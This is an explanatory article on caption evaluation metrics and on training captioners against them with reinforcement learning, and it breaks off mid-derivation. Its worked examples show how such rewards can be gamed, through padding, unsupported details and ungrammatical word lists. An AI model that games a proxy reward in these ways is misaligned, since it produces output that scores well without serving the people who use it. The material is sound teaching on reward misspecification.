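# Trade-offs among multiple proxy rewards when training image captioning models

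## What does it mean to trade one caption metric against another?

An image captioning model, or captioner, takes an image and describes it in a sentence or, in newer systems, a paragraph. Uses of captioning include searching for images by text, making pictures accessible to blind people and helping robots communicate with humans, according to *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2016).

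Having people rate every caption is slow, so developers mostly evaluate captioners with automatic scores. The usual ones compare the generated caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same image. BLEU is roughly the share of the caption's words and short phrases that also occur in a reference. ROUGE gives more weight to how much of a reference the caption recovers, METEOR also counts synonyms and word variants as matches, and CIDEr gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the dataset. Developers can also train a captioner to raise one of these scores, but this may lower another. They then have to decide how much of one score to give up for a gain in the other.

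### Reference captions and the COCO dataset

A picture has many good captions. *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation* (Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2025) shows an image with several valid captions that share no content words. The paper also points out that what makes a caption good depends on its purpose. A caption written for accessibility should replace the image, while a caption in a news article adds to it. Most research aims at replacement, often implicitly.

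Much of the classic work uses COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of Flickr photographs that show several everyday objects in their natural setting. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues collected captions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They told the writers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out unimportant details and proper names, and use at least eight words. A typical result is "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building." Any metric that compares a caption with these references therefore favors captions that follow the same instructions. A captioner that names the building or mentions a small object in the background will rarely get credit for it.

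Each image has at least five reference captions, and 5,000 of the test images have forty. Chen and colleagues collected the larger set because many metrics agree better with human judgement when there are more references. The number of references also changes the scores. They collected one extra human caption per test image and scored it as if a machine had written it. These captions had a BLEU-4 of 0.217 against five references and 0.471 against forty. BLEU-4 counts matching phrases of up to four words, and papers often multiply it by 100, so 0.217 becomes 21.7. The forty-reference figure covers only a subset of the images, but most of the difference presumably comes from having more wordings to match.

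The organisers kept the references for the official test images private and scored submissions on a server. For everyday experiments, researchers mostly use the "Karpathy split", which goes back to *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Fei-Fei, 2014). It has 5,000 COCO images for validation (choosing settings during development) and another 5,000 for testing. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) reports that 113,287 images remain for training, which equals the official training and validation images (82,783 and 40,504) minus those 10,000.

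### Training on the next word

The standard design comes from machine translation. In the captioner of Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, one neural network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another network writes the caption one word at a time. At each step the second network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, typically around 10,000 words, based on the image and the words so far. The probability of a whole caption $S = (S_1, \dots, S_T)$ for an image $I$ is the product of these, or in logarithms

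$$\log p_\theta(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(S_t \mid I, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity as large as possible for the reference captions. Its negative is the cross-entropy loss.

For the bus caption, the model first receives the image and a start marker, and the loss is low if it gives a high probability to "a". It then receives "a" and should predict "large", then receives "a large" and should predict "bus", and so on up to an end-of-sentence marker. The preceding words always come from the reference, even if the model would have predicted different ones.

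When the captioner is in use, it has no reference caption, so it feeds each word it chooses back in as input for the next. (Greedy decoding takes the most probable word each time. Beam search keeps several partial sentences and picks the best at the end, which improved results by about 2 BLEU points in *Show and Tell*.) In training, the model sees only text written by people, so after generating one odd word it has to continue from a kind of sentence it wasn't trained on, and the errors accumulate. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) calls this mismatch exposure bias.

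The loss also measures something different from the metric, so a lower loss does not guarantee a higher BLEU. The loss scores each word against a single reference, while BLEU or CIDEr scores the finished sentence against all the references. If the reference has "large" and the model puts its probability on "big", the loss goes up, although the caption is no worse.

### Why the metrics enter as rewards

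Word-overlap metrics are hard to train on directly because neural networks learn by gradient descent, which uses information about how the objective changes when each parameter moves a little. These scores depend on which words appear in the caption. A tiny change in the parameters usually leaves every word the same, so the score stays flat until a word changes, and then it jumps.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, gets around this. Each word counts as an action, and the finished caption $w$ earns a reward $r(w)$, for instance its CIDEr score. Training then maximises the average reward over the captions the model might write:

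$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\,[\,r(w)\,].$$

For example, suppose a model can write only two captions for an image, a good one with score 0.6 and a poor one with score 0.2, and it writes the good one with probability $p$. The score of its most probable caption is 0.2 for every $p$ below one half and 0.6 for every $p$ above, so there is no slope for training to follow. The average score is $0.2 + 0.4p$, which rises steadily with $p$. In practice, the model samples captions, the metric scores them, and the update makes the better ones more probable. The update needs only the score's value, not its derivative, so it works with any metric. Training on the model's own captions also removes the exposure bias.

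Reinforcement learning does not work from scratch, though. With 10,000 possible words at each of ten to thirty positions, a model with random parameters almost never writes anything that gets a reward, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to converge in a reasonable time. They first trained the model to predict the next word, then moved gradually to training on the reward. Versions of this two-stage method are still in use. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), which describes changes between two aerial or satellite images of the same place, starts with cross-entropy training and introduces the reward afterwards. The results of reinforcement learning therefore depend on the model it starts from.

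Developers can seldom measure what people want from a caption during training, so they optimise a proxy reward, a computable score that they hope correlates with it. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) write $R$ for the proxy and $\hat{R}$ for the reward that reflects the user's actual wishes, and use the established term "reward misspecification" for the gap between them. The gap is clear on COCO, where Liu and colleagues note that human captions scored lower on BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr than those of the systems that won the 2015 challenge, although people were still much better at the task.

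Since no single score can be trusted, researchers report several. Berger and colleagues reviewed 314 papers and found that the vast majority rely on the same five metrics: the four above and SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in a caption with those in the references. With several scores, researchers need to define what counts as "better".

### Dominance and the Pareto front

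Suppose there are $N$ metrics, and write $R_i(\theta)$ for the score of captioner $\theta$ on metric $i$. One captioner dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and strictly better on at least one. In symbols, $\theta'$ dominates $\theta$ when

$$R_i(\theta') \ge R_i(\theta) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad R_j(\theta') > R_j(\theta) \text{ for some } j.$$

This is the usual definition in reinforcement learning with several objectives, and *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (2024) states it in nearly the same form. The Pareto front is the set of captioners that no other captioner dominates:

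$$\mathrm{PF}(\Theta) = \{\theta \in \Theta : \text{no } \theta' \in \Theta \text{ dominates } \theta\},$$

where $\Theta$ is the set of captioners under comparison. Here are four invented captioners, with higher scores better on both metrics.

| Captioner | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 25 |
| B | 34 | 27 |
| C | 33 | 26 |
| D | 30 | 28 |

B beats C on both metrics, so B dominates C, and someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to use C. Nothing in the table dominates A, B or D, so those three form the front. Going from A to B loses 2 points of BLEU-4 and gains 2 points of METEOR, while going from B to D loses 4 points of BLEU-4 and gains only 1 point of METEOR. The front alone can't determine whether either exchange is worthwhile, because that depends on how much the user values a point of each metric.

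C has a higher METEOR than A and a higher BLEU-4 than D. Somebody who had trained only A and C might conclude that gaining 1 point of METEOR requires losing 3 points of BLEU-4. But B beats C on both metrics, so C is simply a weaker model. Two captioners that each score higher on a different metric are therefore weak evidence of a forced trade-off, since a third may beat one of them on both.

Ranzato and colleagues published an early measured example from a related task, writing headlines from the first sentence of a news story. Their model trained only to predict the next word, with no reward, scored 13.01 on ROUGE-2 (a version of ROUGE that counts word pairs) and 8.16 on BLEU. Training on BLEU gave 15.1 and 9.32, so that model dominates the first by scoring higher on both. Training on ROUGE-2 gave 16.22 and 5.80, the best ROUGE-2 of the three and the worst BLEU. Only the two reward-trained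 models are on the front, and choosing between them means giving up about 1 point of ROUGE-2 or 3.5 points of BLEU.

Small gaps between captioners can come from their random starting points. When Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioner from four random starting points, the standard deviations were about 0.3 on CIDEr, 0.1 on BLEU-4 and ROUGE, and 0.04 on METEOR. A captioner that trails another by 0.1 BLEU-4 may therefore be on the front after a rerun. The front also depends on which metrics are included. If C had the highest CIDEr of the four captioners, adding CIDEr to the table would put C on the front.

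### A front is relative to how the models were made

The definition refers to a set $\Theta$, and nobody can list every captioner that could exist. If we add a fifth captioner, E, to the table, with 35 on BLEU-4 and 27.5 on METEOR, it dominates both B and C. The front becomes A, E and D, although B itself has not changed.

Rame and colleagues note that the true front is unknown, because a better starting model, a better learning algorithm, more data or better settings could each improve the scores. An experiment can find only the front among models that one training procedure can reach from one starting point, on one dataset. When they compare two ways of tracing a front, they therefore keep everything else the same.

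Rennie and colleagues trained a simple captioner, which receives one summary of the whole image, separately on CIDEr, BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR. The best scores among these four models were 106.3 on CIDEr, 33.2 on BLEU-4, 55.4 on ROUGE and 25.9 on METEOR, each from a different model. A captioner with attention, which can concentrate on different regions of the image as it writes, averaged 113.8, 34.1, 55.7 and 26.6 after training on CIDEr alone. It beats the four simpler models on all four metrics, so the compromises among them no longer matter to anyone who can train the stronger design. The margin on ROUGE is thin, but the other three are well outside the variation between runs. A claim that training on BLEU lowers METEOR is therefore incomplete without the model, the data and the training recipe.

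### From BLEU to language-model judges

Training on caption metrics began with BLEU. In 2015 Ranzato and colleagues raised BLEU-4 on COCO from 27.8 to 29.16 by using it as the reward. In 2016 Rennie and colleagues turned to CIDEr because training on it also raised the other scores, and Liu and colleagues trained on weighted mixtures of metrics. Since 2025 much of the work has moved to long, detailed captions and adopted new proxies for them. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) lists rewards based on how closely a caption matches the image, how well a second model can redraw the image from the caption, and how many questions about the image a model can answer from the caption. *CCCaption* (2026) rewards completeness (how many facts in the image the caption covers) and correctness (how many of the caption's claims the image supports). In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) use language models to check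 a caption's individual claims and grade its prose. They report that earlier systems of this kind often improved one aspect of quality while worsening others or improving them only modestly.

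## What does each metric reward, and when do two of them disagree?

The usual caption metrics measure different things, so they can rank the same two captions in opposite orders. Suppose an image has two reference captions, "a brown dog runs on the beach near the water" and "a dog runs on the sand". Caption A is "a dog on the beach", and caption B is "a brown dog runs on the beach near some people". Caption A is short, and the references support every word. Caption B has more detail, but neither reference mentions people, and there may be none in the picture. BLEU-1 is slightly higher for A (0.819 against 0.800), while ROUGE-L is higher for B (0.819 against 0.772).

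Most of the metrics below count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words, so "on the beach" is a 3-gram. Precision is the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in the references. Recall is the share of a reference's n-grams that also occur in the caption.

### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed the metric for machine translation. It is built on precision, with a cap on repeated words. Without the cap, a translation that consists of "the" seven times would have perfect precision whenever a reference contains "the". BLEU counts an n-gram at most as often as it occurs in any single reference. If that reference is "The cat is on the mat", only two of the seven count, and the precision is 2/7. For n-grams $\omega$ of length $n$, the clipped precision is

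$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{\omega} \min\big(h_\omega(c),\ \max_j h_\omega(s_j)\big)}{\sum_{c}\sum_{\omega} h_\omega(c)},$$

where $h_\omega(c)$ is the number of times $\omega$ occurs in caption $c$, and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ are the references for that image. The outer sum runs over every caption in the test set.

Precision alone would favor very short captions, since "of the" matches almost anything. BLEU therefore multiplies by a brevity penalty. Let $\ell_c$ be the total number of words in the captions and $\ell_s$ the total length of the references, taking for each caption the reference closest to it in length. Then

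$$\mathrm{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \ell_c > \ell_s \\ e^{\,1-\ell_s/\ell_c} & \text{if } \ell_c \le \ell_s \end{cases} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{BLEU-}N = \mathrm{BP}\cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}.$$

BLEU-1 counts only single-word matches. All five words of caption A occur in the references, so $p_1 = 1$. The reference closest in length has six words, so caption A's score is reduced to $e^{1-6/5} = 0.819$ by the brevity penalty. Caption B has ten words, like the first reference, so it has no penalty. Eight of its words match (all but "some" and "people"), so it scores 0.800.

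Caption A lost this much only because it is one word short. Adding any sixth word, even an irrelevant one like "yesterday", would remove the penalty and raise BLEU-1 to 5/6, or 0.833. A second "the" would raise it to 1, because the first reference contains that word twice.

BLEU-4 gives a very different result:

| | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Brevity penalty | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
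| Caption A | 5/5 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0.819 | 0 |
| Caption B | 8/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 1 | 0.760 |

For B, the four fractions multiply to 1/3, and the fourth root of 1/3 is 0.760. A has no matching 4-gram, so its product is zero whatever the other fractions are. A one-word edit turns A into "A dog runs on the beach", which scores a perfect 1 on BLEU-4 because each of its phrases of up to four words occurs in one reference or the other, although neither reference contains the whole sentence. BLEU-4 rewards captions made of stock phrases that the reference writers are likely to have used.

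BLEU deliberately omits recall. Papineni and colleagues illustrate why with three references: "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". Including every reference word would produce "I always invariably perpetually do", which is worse than any of the three. The other metrics have to handle this problem differently.

### Why BLEU needs smoothing as a reward

Caption A scores zero because BLEU was applied to a single sentence. Papineni and colleagues noted that the formula is harsh when one of the n-gram precisions is zero, but expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. It is common for single sentences, and Chen and colleagues warn that BLEU performs poorly on them because longer n-grams rarely match.

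Suppose a test set has only two images, both with the references above, and a captioner writes A for one and B for the other. BLEU adds up the counts from both captions before dividing, so the precisions are 13/15, 10/13, 7/11 and 5/9. The captions have 15 words against 16 in the closest references, so the penalty is 0.936. The resulting score is 0.652, whereas averaging the two separate scores, 0 and 0.760, gives 0.380. The gap shrinks quickly with more text. Papineni and colleagues divided 500 translated sentences into blocks of 25. For each of five sets of translations, the average block score was within about 0.003 of the score for all 500 sentences.

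Reinforcement learning usually rewards one caption at a time, so a caption with no matching four-word sequence gets an unsmoothed BLEU-4 reward of zero. "A dog on the beach" then gets the same reward as a string of random words, and training can't favor the better caption. Smoothing lets the reward separate a decent short caption from nonsense by keeping the precisions above zero. One simple version adds 1 to the top and bottom of each fraction for n-grams of two or more words. A's fractions become 5/5, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and its score rises from 0 to 0.495, while B's rises from 0.760 to 0.782.

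A captioner trained this way is optimized for a different BLEU from the one in the results table. The reward is an average of smoothed sentence scores, while the evaluation metric is a single unsmoothed score for the whole test set. The evaluation metric also applies the brevity penalty to the total length of all captions, so a long caption for one image can make up for a short one elsewhere. Papineni and colleagues chose pooling partly to allow this. The reward applies the penalty to each caption separately, so every short caption is penalized.

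### ROUGE-L

Lin published ROUGE in 2004 for judging summaries, and captioning mostly uses the variant ROUGE-L. It is based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. All of caption A is a subsequence of the first reference, because "a", "dog", "on", "the" and "beach" occur there in that order. The COCO version takes the best precision and the best recall over the references,

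$$P = \max_j \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(c, s_j)}{|c|}, \qquad R = \max_j \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(c, s_j)}{|s_j|}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P},$$

where $|c|$ is the number of words in the caption. The server sets $\beta = 1.2$, which gives recall somewhat more weight than precision.

| | LCS with the 10-word reference | LCS with the 6-word reference | Best precision | Best recall |
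|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A (5 words) | 5 | 4 | 5/5 | 4/6 |
| Caption B (10 words) | 8 | 5 | 8/10 | 5/6 |

With $\beta^2 = 1.44$, the scores are

$$\text{A: } \frac{2.44 \times 1 \times 0.667}{0.667 + 1.44 \times 1} = 0.772, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{2.44 \times 0.8 \times 0.833}{0.833 + 1.44 \times 0.8} = 0.819.$$

In both cases the best precision comes from the first reference and the best recall from the second. A copy of the COCO code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, takes these two maxima separately. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) instead describes ROUGE-L as computing a score against each reference and keeping the highest. That version gives A 0.716 and B 0.800. B still scores higher, but a difference of 0.056 for the same caption is larger than many of the improvements that papers report, so ROUGE-L figures from different code are hard to compare.

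B wins on ROUGE-L even if there are no people in the picture, because the formula doesn't use the image. The two unmatched words lower B's precision to 0.8, but the extra matching words ("brown", "runs" and "near") make up for that. "Some elephants" would lower precision by the same amount, and so would a correct mention of people whom both reference writers left out.

Without its last three words, B becomes "a brown dog runs on the beach" (caption C), which scores 0.894. So ROUGE-L does penalize B for the invented people, but not enough to rank it below A.

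Because the best recall counts, the easiest way to raise the score is usually to cover the shortest reference. Inserting "runs" into A raises its score from 0.772 to 0.894. Adding "sand" as well gives "a dog runs on the beach sand", which is clumsier but scores 0.936 because it contains every word of the second reference in order.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, wanted a translation metric that works on single sentences and includes recall. METEOR pairs up the words of the two sentences, each word with at most one partner. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem ("computers" and "computer"), then synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. If several pairings are equally large, it takes the one with the fewest crossings. With $P$ and $R$ as the shares of paired words in the caption and the reference, the 2005 formula is

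$$F = \frac{10\,P R}{R + 9P}, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F\left(1 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matches}}\right)^3\right).$$

A chunk is a group of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. Banerjee and Lavie compare "the president spoke to the audience" with "the president then spoke to the audience". All six words match, in two chunks, so the penalty is $0.5 \times (2/6)^3$, or about 2 percent. If no two matches were adjacent, the penalty would be 50 percent.

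METEOR scores the caption against each reference separately and keeps the highest score, so it avoids rewarding a caption for stringing together synonyms from different references, as in "always invariably perpetually". Caption A scores highest against the second reference, at 0.636, with four matches in two chunks. Caption B scores highest against the first, at 0.799, with eight matches in a single chunk. Later versions of METEOR changed the constants and added paraphrases, so COCO's code would give different scores.

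METEOR's formula weights recall nine times as heavily as precision, so wrong guesses lower the score only slightly. Caption C, which ends at "beach", gets 0.793, slightly less than B with its unsupported people. Of the three extra words in B, "near" matches the first reference, and this gain in recall outweighs the loss in precision from the other two. Against that reference alone, the longer ending raises the score from 0.721 to 0.799. A captioner trained on METEOR can therefore benefit from adding plausible details even if most of them are wrong. Banerjee and Lavie favored recall because, on Chinese-to-English translations, recall alone tracked human ratings much better than precision alone. However, they were scoring finished translations and did not train a system to raise the score.

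### CIDEr and CIDEr-D

BLEU gives a match on "on the" the same credit as a match on "brown dog". Vedantam and colleagues designed CIDEr for captions and gave rare n-grams their extra weight through TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), a standard weighting from text search. For an n-gram $\omega$ in a sentence $s$,

$$g_\omega(s) = \frac{h_\omega(s)}{\sum_{\omega'} h_{\omega'}(s)} \cdot \log\frac{|I|}{\text{number of images with } \omega \text{ in a reference}},$$

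where $|I|$ is the number of images in the dataset. The first factor is the n-gram's share of the sentence. The second is zero for an n-gram that occurs in the references of every image, and it grows as the n-gram gets rarer. Each sentence then becomes a list of such weights, $g^n(s)$, for each n-gram length $n$, and CIDEr compares the lists by their cosine, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they share nothing:

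$$\text{CIDEr}_n(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}, \qquad \text{CIDEr} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\text{CIDEr}_n.$$

Computing this for the two dog captions requires a dataset, so this example uses an invented one with 10,000 images. The words "a", "on" and "the" appear in the references for every image and get weight 0. "Dog", "beach" and "sand" each appear for 10 images, and the remaining words for 1,000 each. With base-10 logarithms (the base cancels out in the cosine, as does sentence length), the rare words get weight 3 and the others weight 1. Caption A has only two words with nonzero weight, "dog" and "beach". Its cosine with the first reference is $18/(\sqrt{18}\sqrt{22}) = 0.905$ and with the second $9/(\sqrt{18}\sqrt{19}) = 0.487$, so its CIDEr$_1$ is their average, 0.696. Caption B's cosines are 0.934 and 0.478,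 which give it a slightly higher CIDEr$_1$ of 0.706.

Now suppose that "people" is also rare in the dataset, appearing in the references for only 10 images. A still scores 0.696, but B drops to 0.608, even though the captions and their references haven't changed and "people" isn't in these references. These scores cover only the single-word part of CIDEr, and B would probably regain the lead on the longer n-grams, where it copies much more of the first reference. But the example shows that a caption's score depends on unrelated images. If a developer takes the word frequencies from the training set for the reward and from the test set for the evaluation, the same caption with the same references gets two different scores. If the dataset has only one image, every n-gram in its references has weight $\log 1 = 0$ and the score is undefined.

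The example also suggests that an easy way to raise CIDEr is to name the rare thing that most of the references name. Common words have little effect on the score whether or not they match, but a wrong guess at a rare word lowers it a lot. A captioner that isn't sure it sees a dachshund may score higher by writing "dog".

CIDEr averages over the references, whereas BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR use the best match. More references make a close match more likely, but they don't bring a caption much closer to the average. Chen and colleagues collected extra human captions to test against. With forty references instead of five, BLEU-4 more than doubled, METEOR rose from 0.252 to 0.335 and ROUGE-L from 0.484 to 0.626. CIDEr-D, the version COCO uses, rose only from 0.854 to 0.910.

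Vedantam and colleagues introduced CIDEr-D because they expected people to optimise systems for the metric. The original CIDEr reduced words to their stems, so a caption with the wrong verb form lost nothing, and CIDEr-D drops this step. Repeating high-confidence words in a long sentence could also raise the original score. CIDEr-D adds a penalty for differing in length from the reference. Because a captioner could still fill the right length with repeated words, it also clips the count of each n-gram to the count in the reference:

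$$\text{CIDEr-D}_n(c) = \frac{10}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-\frac{(|c|-|s_j|)^2}{2\cdot 6^2}} \cdot \frac{\min\big(g^n(c),\, g^n(s_j)\big)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\lVert g^n(c)\rVert\,\lVert g^n(s_j)\rVert}.$$

The length penalty is mild for small differences. A caption two words longer or shorter than a reference loses about 5 percent of its credit for that reference. Caption A is five words shorter than the first reference and loses 29 percent, while B is four words longer than the second and loses 20 percent.

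The factor of 10 makes the maximum score 10. Papers often multiply the score by another 100, so the CIDEr of 106.3 that Rennie and colleagues reported is 1.063 out of 10 on this scale. The survey *Video Description* (2018) calls CIDEr-D the most popular version, and "CIDEr" in a results table usually means CIDEr-D, but not every paper makes this clear. For example, *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which generates descriptions of traffic scenes, prints the original formula without the length penalty.

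### SPICE

Captions can share long phrases and still describe completely different pictures. *SPICE* (Anderson, Fernando and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two COCO captions, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field". With the first as the only reference, the second has a BLEU-4 of 0.418, almost entirely because both contain "standing on top of a".

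SPICE compares what the sentences claim. A parser, a program that analyzes the grammar of a sentence, turns each caption into a scene graph of objects, attributes and relations. The first caption above contains the claims that there is a girl, that she is young, that she is standing, that there is a court, that it is a tennis court and that the girl is on top of it. SPICE merges the graphs of all the references, combining synonymous objects, and then counts the matching claims. If $T(c)$ and $T(S)$ are the sets of claims in the caption and in the merged references,

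$$P = \frac{|T(c)\otimes T(S)|}{|T(c)|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T(c)\otimes T(S)|}{|T(S)|}, \qquad \text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $\otimes$ picks out the matches. Words match if they have the same base form or are WordNet synonyms. A claim gets no partial credit, because relations like "on" are so common that they mean little when attached to the wrong object. The giraffe caption shares no complete claim with the girl caption and scores 0.

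Reading the dog captions by hand in the same way gives nine claims for the two references together. The objects are a dog, a beach, water and sand. The dog is brown, running, on the beach and on the sand, and something is near the water. Caption A contains three claims (dog, beach, dog on beach), which all match, so its SPICE is $2 \times 3/(3+9) = 0.5$. Caption B contains seven, of which five match, and gets 0.625. Caption C, which is caption B without the people, gets 0.714. The actual parser may divide the sentences somewhat differently.

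The second reference by itself would score only 0.615, less than B, because it omits most of what the first one mentions. A caption gets a perfect SPICE score only if it includes every claim that any reference writer made, so the metric favors captions with many details. SPICE doesn't require a caption to be a sentence. If the parser recognizes each word as an object, the list "dog, beach, water, sand" also scores 0.615 and beats caption A. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that a system could game the metric by producing objects, attributes and relations without regard for grammar. They suggest adding a measure of fluency where captions may be badly formed. SPICE has an advantage over CIDEr in that it uses no word frequencies from a dataset, so a caption's score depends only on the caption and its own references.

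### CLIPScore

All the metrics so far ignore the image. CLIPScore, from Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, ignores the references instead. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on 400 million images with their captions from the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers (512 of them in the version used here) and the other does the same for a text. Training made the two lists similar when the image and the caption belonged together and dissimilar when they did not. To score a caption, Hessel and colleagues put "A photo depicts" in front of it, run both networks, and compute

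$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max\big(\cos(c, v),\, 0\big),$$

where $c$ and $v$ now stand for the two lists of numbers. The score of a whole test set is the plain average over its images.

*A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives CLIPScore's range as 0 to 2.5, which is what the formula allows. But Hessel and colleagues observed cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and chose the factor 2.5 to stretch these to roughly 0 to 1. When reference captions are available, their RefCLIPScore takes the harmonic mean of CLIPScore and the cosine between the caption and the most similar reference.

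We can't tell whether caption A or B has the higher CLIPScore without seeing the picture. If there are people on the beach, B may score higher for mentioning them, even though the references don't. If there are none, B will probably score lower. The effect depends on what CLIP detects. CLIP shrinks the whole image to 224 by 224 pixels and summarizes it in one list of numbers, which a few small figures in the distance may hardly change.

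It is harder to predict how a model could raise CLIPScore without improving its captions than it is for the other metrics, because the CLIPScore formula contains a trained network. Any wording that moves the text embedding closer to the image embedding raises the score. Words that often accompanied similar pictures on the web are obvious candidates. The formula has no separate term for grammar, length or repetition.

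### Where the rankings differ

These are the scores that can be calculated without a dataset or the image, including those for caption C ("a brown dog runs on the beach"). METEOR uses the 2005 constants, and SPICE is calculated by hand.

| Caption | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.819 | 0 | 0.772 | 0.636 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.819 | 0.799 | 0.625 |
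| C | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.894 | 0.793 | 0.714 |

BLEU-1 is the only metric that ranks A above B, and the difference comes from length. A has perfect precision but incurs a brevity penalty, while B has two unmatched words and no penalty. B scores higher on the metrics that include recall and on BLEU-4, which needs long matching phrases. Caption C dominates A, so a captioner able to write C has no reason to choose A for its BLEU-1 score. Between B and C, B scores 0.006 higher on METEOR, but it is the wrong choice if the picture has no people in it.

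Hessel and colleagues measured how well the metrics detect this kind of error on real captions. They used the FOIL dataset, which contains COCO captions made false by changing one noun phrase, for example from "motorcycle" to "bicycle". For each of 32,000 images, they checked whether a metric scored the true caption higher than the false one, which random guessing would do half the time. The reference-based metrics could use one or four other human captions of the same image.

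| Metric | Correct with one reference | Correct with four references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 66.5% | 82.6% |
| ROUGE-L | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| METEOR | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| SPICE | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| CIDEr | 82.5% | 90.6% |
| CLIPScore (no references) | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| RefCLIPScore | 91.0% | 92.6% |

With four references, BLEU-4 is right on 82.6 percent of the pairs and CIDEr on 90.6 percent, so the two must disagree on at least 8 percent of them, even though the captions in a pair differ in only one noun phrase. BLEU-4 probably does poorly with one reference because many captions share no 4-gram with it, which leaves both captions in a pair with a score of zero. CIDEr probably beats ROUGE-L because the changed word is a noun, usually one of the rarer words in the sentence, and CIDEr gives rarer words extra weight while ROUGE-L weights all words equally. CLIPScore does better than any of the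 five older metrics when there is only one reference, but CIDEr overtakes it when there are four. RefCLIPScore, which combines the image and the references, does best with either one reference or four.

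## What happens to the other metrics when a captioner is trained on one?

The effect on the other metrics depends on which one the captioner is trained on. When Rennie and colleagues trained the same captioner on each of four metrics in turn, training on CIDEr also raised BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR, but training on METEOR lowered the other three.

### The policy gradient

Training maximizes the average reward $J(\theta)$ over the captions the model might write. There are far too many possible captions to compute this average, or its slope, directly. But the average is a sum over captions, and $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) = \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) / p_\theta(w)$, so

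$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_w r(w)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) = \sum_w p_\theta(w)\, r(w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w) = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(w)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is again an average over the model's own captions, so a few samples can estimate it. The training program samples a caption, scores it, and moves the parameters in the direction that makes this caption more probable, by an amount proportional to the score. Williams introduced this method, called REINFORCE, in 1992.

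The caption metrics are never negative, so plain REINFORCE makes every sampled caption more probable unless its score is zero. Good captions win only because they get a larger push. The estimate is right on average but very noisy, and the usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. As long as $b$ doesn't depend on the sampled caption, the average stays the same, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\,\big] = b\sum_w \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_w p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

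The probabilities of all captions add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their sum has no slope.

The captions from the previous section illustrate how a baseline helps. Caption A is "a dog on the beach", and caption B is "a brown dog runs on the beach near some people". Suppose that after the word "a" the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "brown" a probability of 0.4, and that "dog" always leads to A and "brown" always leads to B. The network computes a raw score for each word and converts these scores into probabilities. With BLEU-1 as the reward (0.819 for A, 0.800 for B), the gradient for the raw score of "brown" is $0.800 \times 0.6 = 0.48$ if the model samples B and $0.819 \times (-0.4) = -0.33$ if it samples A. The average of these values, weighted by the probability of each caption, is about $-0.0045$. If we subtract a baseline of 0.819 from the reward, the two values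 become $-0.011$ and 0. Their average is the same, but each is now much closer to it, so a single sample gives a better estimate.

### Self-critical training

In self-critical training (SCST), Rennie and colleagues use the score of the model's own greedy caption $\hat{w}$ as the baseline. For a sampled caption $w^s$, the estimate is

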